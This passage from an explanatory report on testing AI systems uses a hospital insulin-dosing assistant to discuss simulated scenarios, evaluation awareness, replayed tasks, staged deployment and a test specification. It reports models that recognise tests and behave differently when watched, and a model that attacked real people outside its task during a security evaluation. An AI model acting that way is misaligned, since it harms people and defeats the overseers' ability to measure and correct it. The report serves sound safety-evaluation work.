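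Souly and colleagues found a similar problem. They had told the evaluator to look for misalignment, and it sometimes made harmless tasks sound suspicious. For example, it turned a task about improving a model's mathematics into one about teaching models to do pupils' homework, which the tested models sometimes refused. When the researchers removed the instruction, refusals fell for Sonnet 4.5 but rose slightly for the early Opus 4.5. Running several versions of a scenario shows whether the result depends on artificial details like these, though it doesn't remove them.

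SAFE has no users, and the AISI study uses a model to play them. The lack of real users matters more for a dosing assistant, whose errors reach patients only if people let them through, than for sabotage by an assistant that works alone. In the Oxford trial of medical chatbots, people using the models did far worse than the models alone, which is a good reason not to replace the hospital's doctors with a simulation.

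### Models that suspect a test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) warned that several properties that make AI systems easy to monitor are weakening. In 96% of cases in one of AISI's tests, a pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its thoughts.

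The 96% does not mean that the model behaved differently in 96% of cases. A model can consider that it is in a test, decide that it probably isn't, and carry on. It can also be sure that it is in a test and act exactly as it would elsewhere, which cheema (2026) calls "evaluation invariance" in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. The paper criticises Anthropic for reporting too little about this property. By Anthropic's measure, suspicion of a test shaped a choice in 43% of its audits of Mythos 5.2, but cheema points out that the company says little about whether the model behaved better or worse as a result.

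In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models behaved in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six behaved worse in the tests, although models might be expected to behave better when they suspect a test. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did. The correct purpose and an incorrect one moved the results substantially in opposite directions. A model that misreads an insulin scenario as a test of obedience might approve a dose that it would question in a hospital.

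Bad behaviour in a test is still a warning, even if the model thought nothing was real. AISI learned this in July 2026, when Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the task during a security evaluation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure.

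Good behaviour is harder to interpret. If a model suspects a test in 96% of cases and does nothing wrong, the researcher has learned little about how it acts when it suspects nothing. The other 4% of cases may be too few to draw conclusions from, and they may differ from the rest in other ways.

### Expert review, replayed tasks and staged trials

Outside reviewers can catch unrealistic details before anyone runs the test. In *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026) used short written scenarios of AI harm that members of the public had rated from 1 to 5 for severity, number of people affected and plausibility. The researchers then generated new versions and excluded those that scored below 3 for plausibility. A hospital could ask ward nurses and pharmacists to rate its scenarios in the same way and explain what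 would never happen on their ward. Reviewers may reject a real danger because they have never seen it, so the team should ask for their reasons before dropping a scenario.

Replaying real tasks deals more directly with models that suspect a test. Souly and colleagues summarised tasks from records of their own staff's work with Claude Code, ran them through the simulation, and asked models to tell the simulated work from the real work. The best model was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so the simulation was fairly convincing. All the models they tested this way could still recognise the sabotage scenarios, often because the tasks were unusually sensitive.

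This distinction between surroundings and tasks matters when choosing what to study. Nobody can replay a task that no model has yet done, so a test of an unprecedented use will probably look like a test. But insulin dosing is routine, and a hospital has thousands of old records, so the team can take a real patient's record and change one line.

Some failures appear only in real use. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Mythos Preview's most concerning behaviours emerged during monitored use inside Anthropic, after a 24-hour review. The institute considers testing before deployment necessary but argues that control should depend more on staged deployment, live monitoring and incident handling.

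The hospital could begin with a silent stage, in which the assistant proposes doses without showing them to the doctors, and researchers compare them with what the doctors ordered. At 200 decisions a day, three months would yield about 18,000, including roughly 36 for patients whose steroids had just stopped. At the error rate assumed earlier, the assistant would get about 11 of those 36 wrong, but no patient would receive those doses. The hospital could then show the proposals to doctors on one ward, with the pharmacist's check in place, before extending them to other wards.

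Field trials are slow, and researchers can't ethically create the worst case on a real ward. The built scenario should come first, because the hospital will then know what to look for in the silent stage.

### A specification for the dosing assistant

The steroid scenario needs two tests, one of the assistant and one of the doctors. The numbers below are invented, but a real specification would need the same entries.

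| Part | Specification |
|---|---|
| System and permissions | The version of the assistant that the hospital plans to use, on a training copy of the records; it can read notes and medication lists and propose a dose, but not order one |
| People | 40 ward doctors, who know that they are trying out a dosing tool but not which errors to expect |
| Task | Set tonight's insulin for 20 patients in 30 minutes |
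| Failure | The assistant repeats a dose of 24 units after the steroid has stopped, when the patient needs 12 |
| Path to harm | The doctor approves, the pharmacist's range check passes, the nurse gives the dose and the patient's blood sugar falls overnight |
| Chance to notice | A note from the previous day records that the steroid has stopped, and a bedtime blood test may show a low reading |
| Test of the assistant | 200 real records in two copies, one with the steroid continuing and one with it stopped; count the unsafe proposals in each |
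| Test of the doctors | Each doctor sees 18 correct proposals and 2 planted errors; count how many of the 80 errors they approve |
| Review | Two diabetes specialists and a ward pharmacist confirm the correct doses and reject implausible records |
| Decision rule, set in advance | The hospital keeps the pharmacist's check if doctors approve more than 5% of the errors |

Suppose the assistant proposes an unsafe dose in 60 of the 200 records where the steroid has stopped and in 2 of the 200 where it continues. The hospital could then claim that this version of the assistant often overlooks a stopped steroid. The true rate of unsafe doses in such records is probably about 24–37%, and because the two sets of records are matching copies, other details in them are unlikely to explain the difference.

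Suppose also that the doctors approve 48 of the 80 planted errors, or 60%. The hospital could claim that its doctors don't reliably catch this mistake, and under its own rule it would have to keep the pharmacist's check. It would also have good reason to improve that check, since a dose of 24 units passes it.

The 60% would be a less exact guide to what happens on the ward. In the test, one proposal in ten is wrong, but at the rates assumed earlier, this error would affect only about one real proposal in 1,700. Doctors would therefore have less reason to stay alert and might miss more errors. But they may check more carefully when a real patient could die.

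Multiplying the two results suggests that doctors would approve an unsafe dose for 18% of these patients, or about 26 of the 146 a year in the earlier example. The hospital's records would also need to confirm how often steroids are stopped, and the estimate assumes that doctors catch the assistant's own errors as often as the planted ones. It does not estimate deaths, because a nurse might see the low reading at bedtime and treat it.

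If the assistant made no unsafe proposals in the 200 records with a stopped steroid, its error rate in such cases would probably be below 1.5%. But the hospital could not assume the same rate for blood thinners or for the next version of the model. The result also would not justify dropping the pharmacist's check, which guards against other errors such as missing doses, mistimed doses and an 80 in place of an 8.
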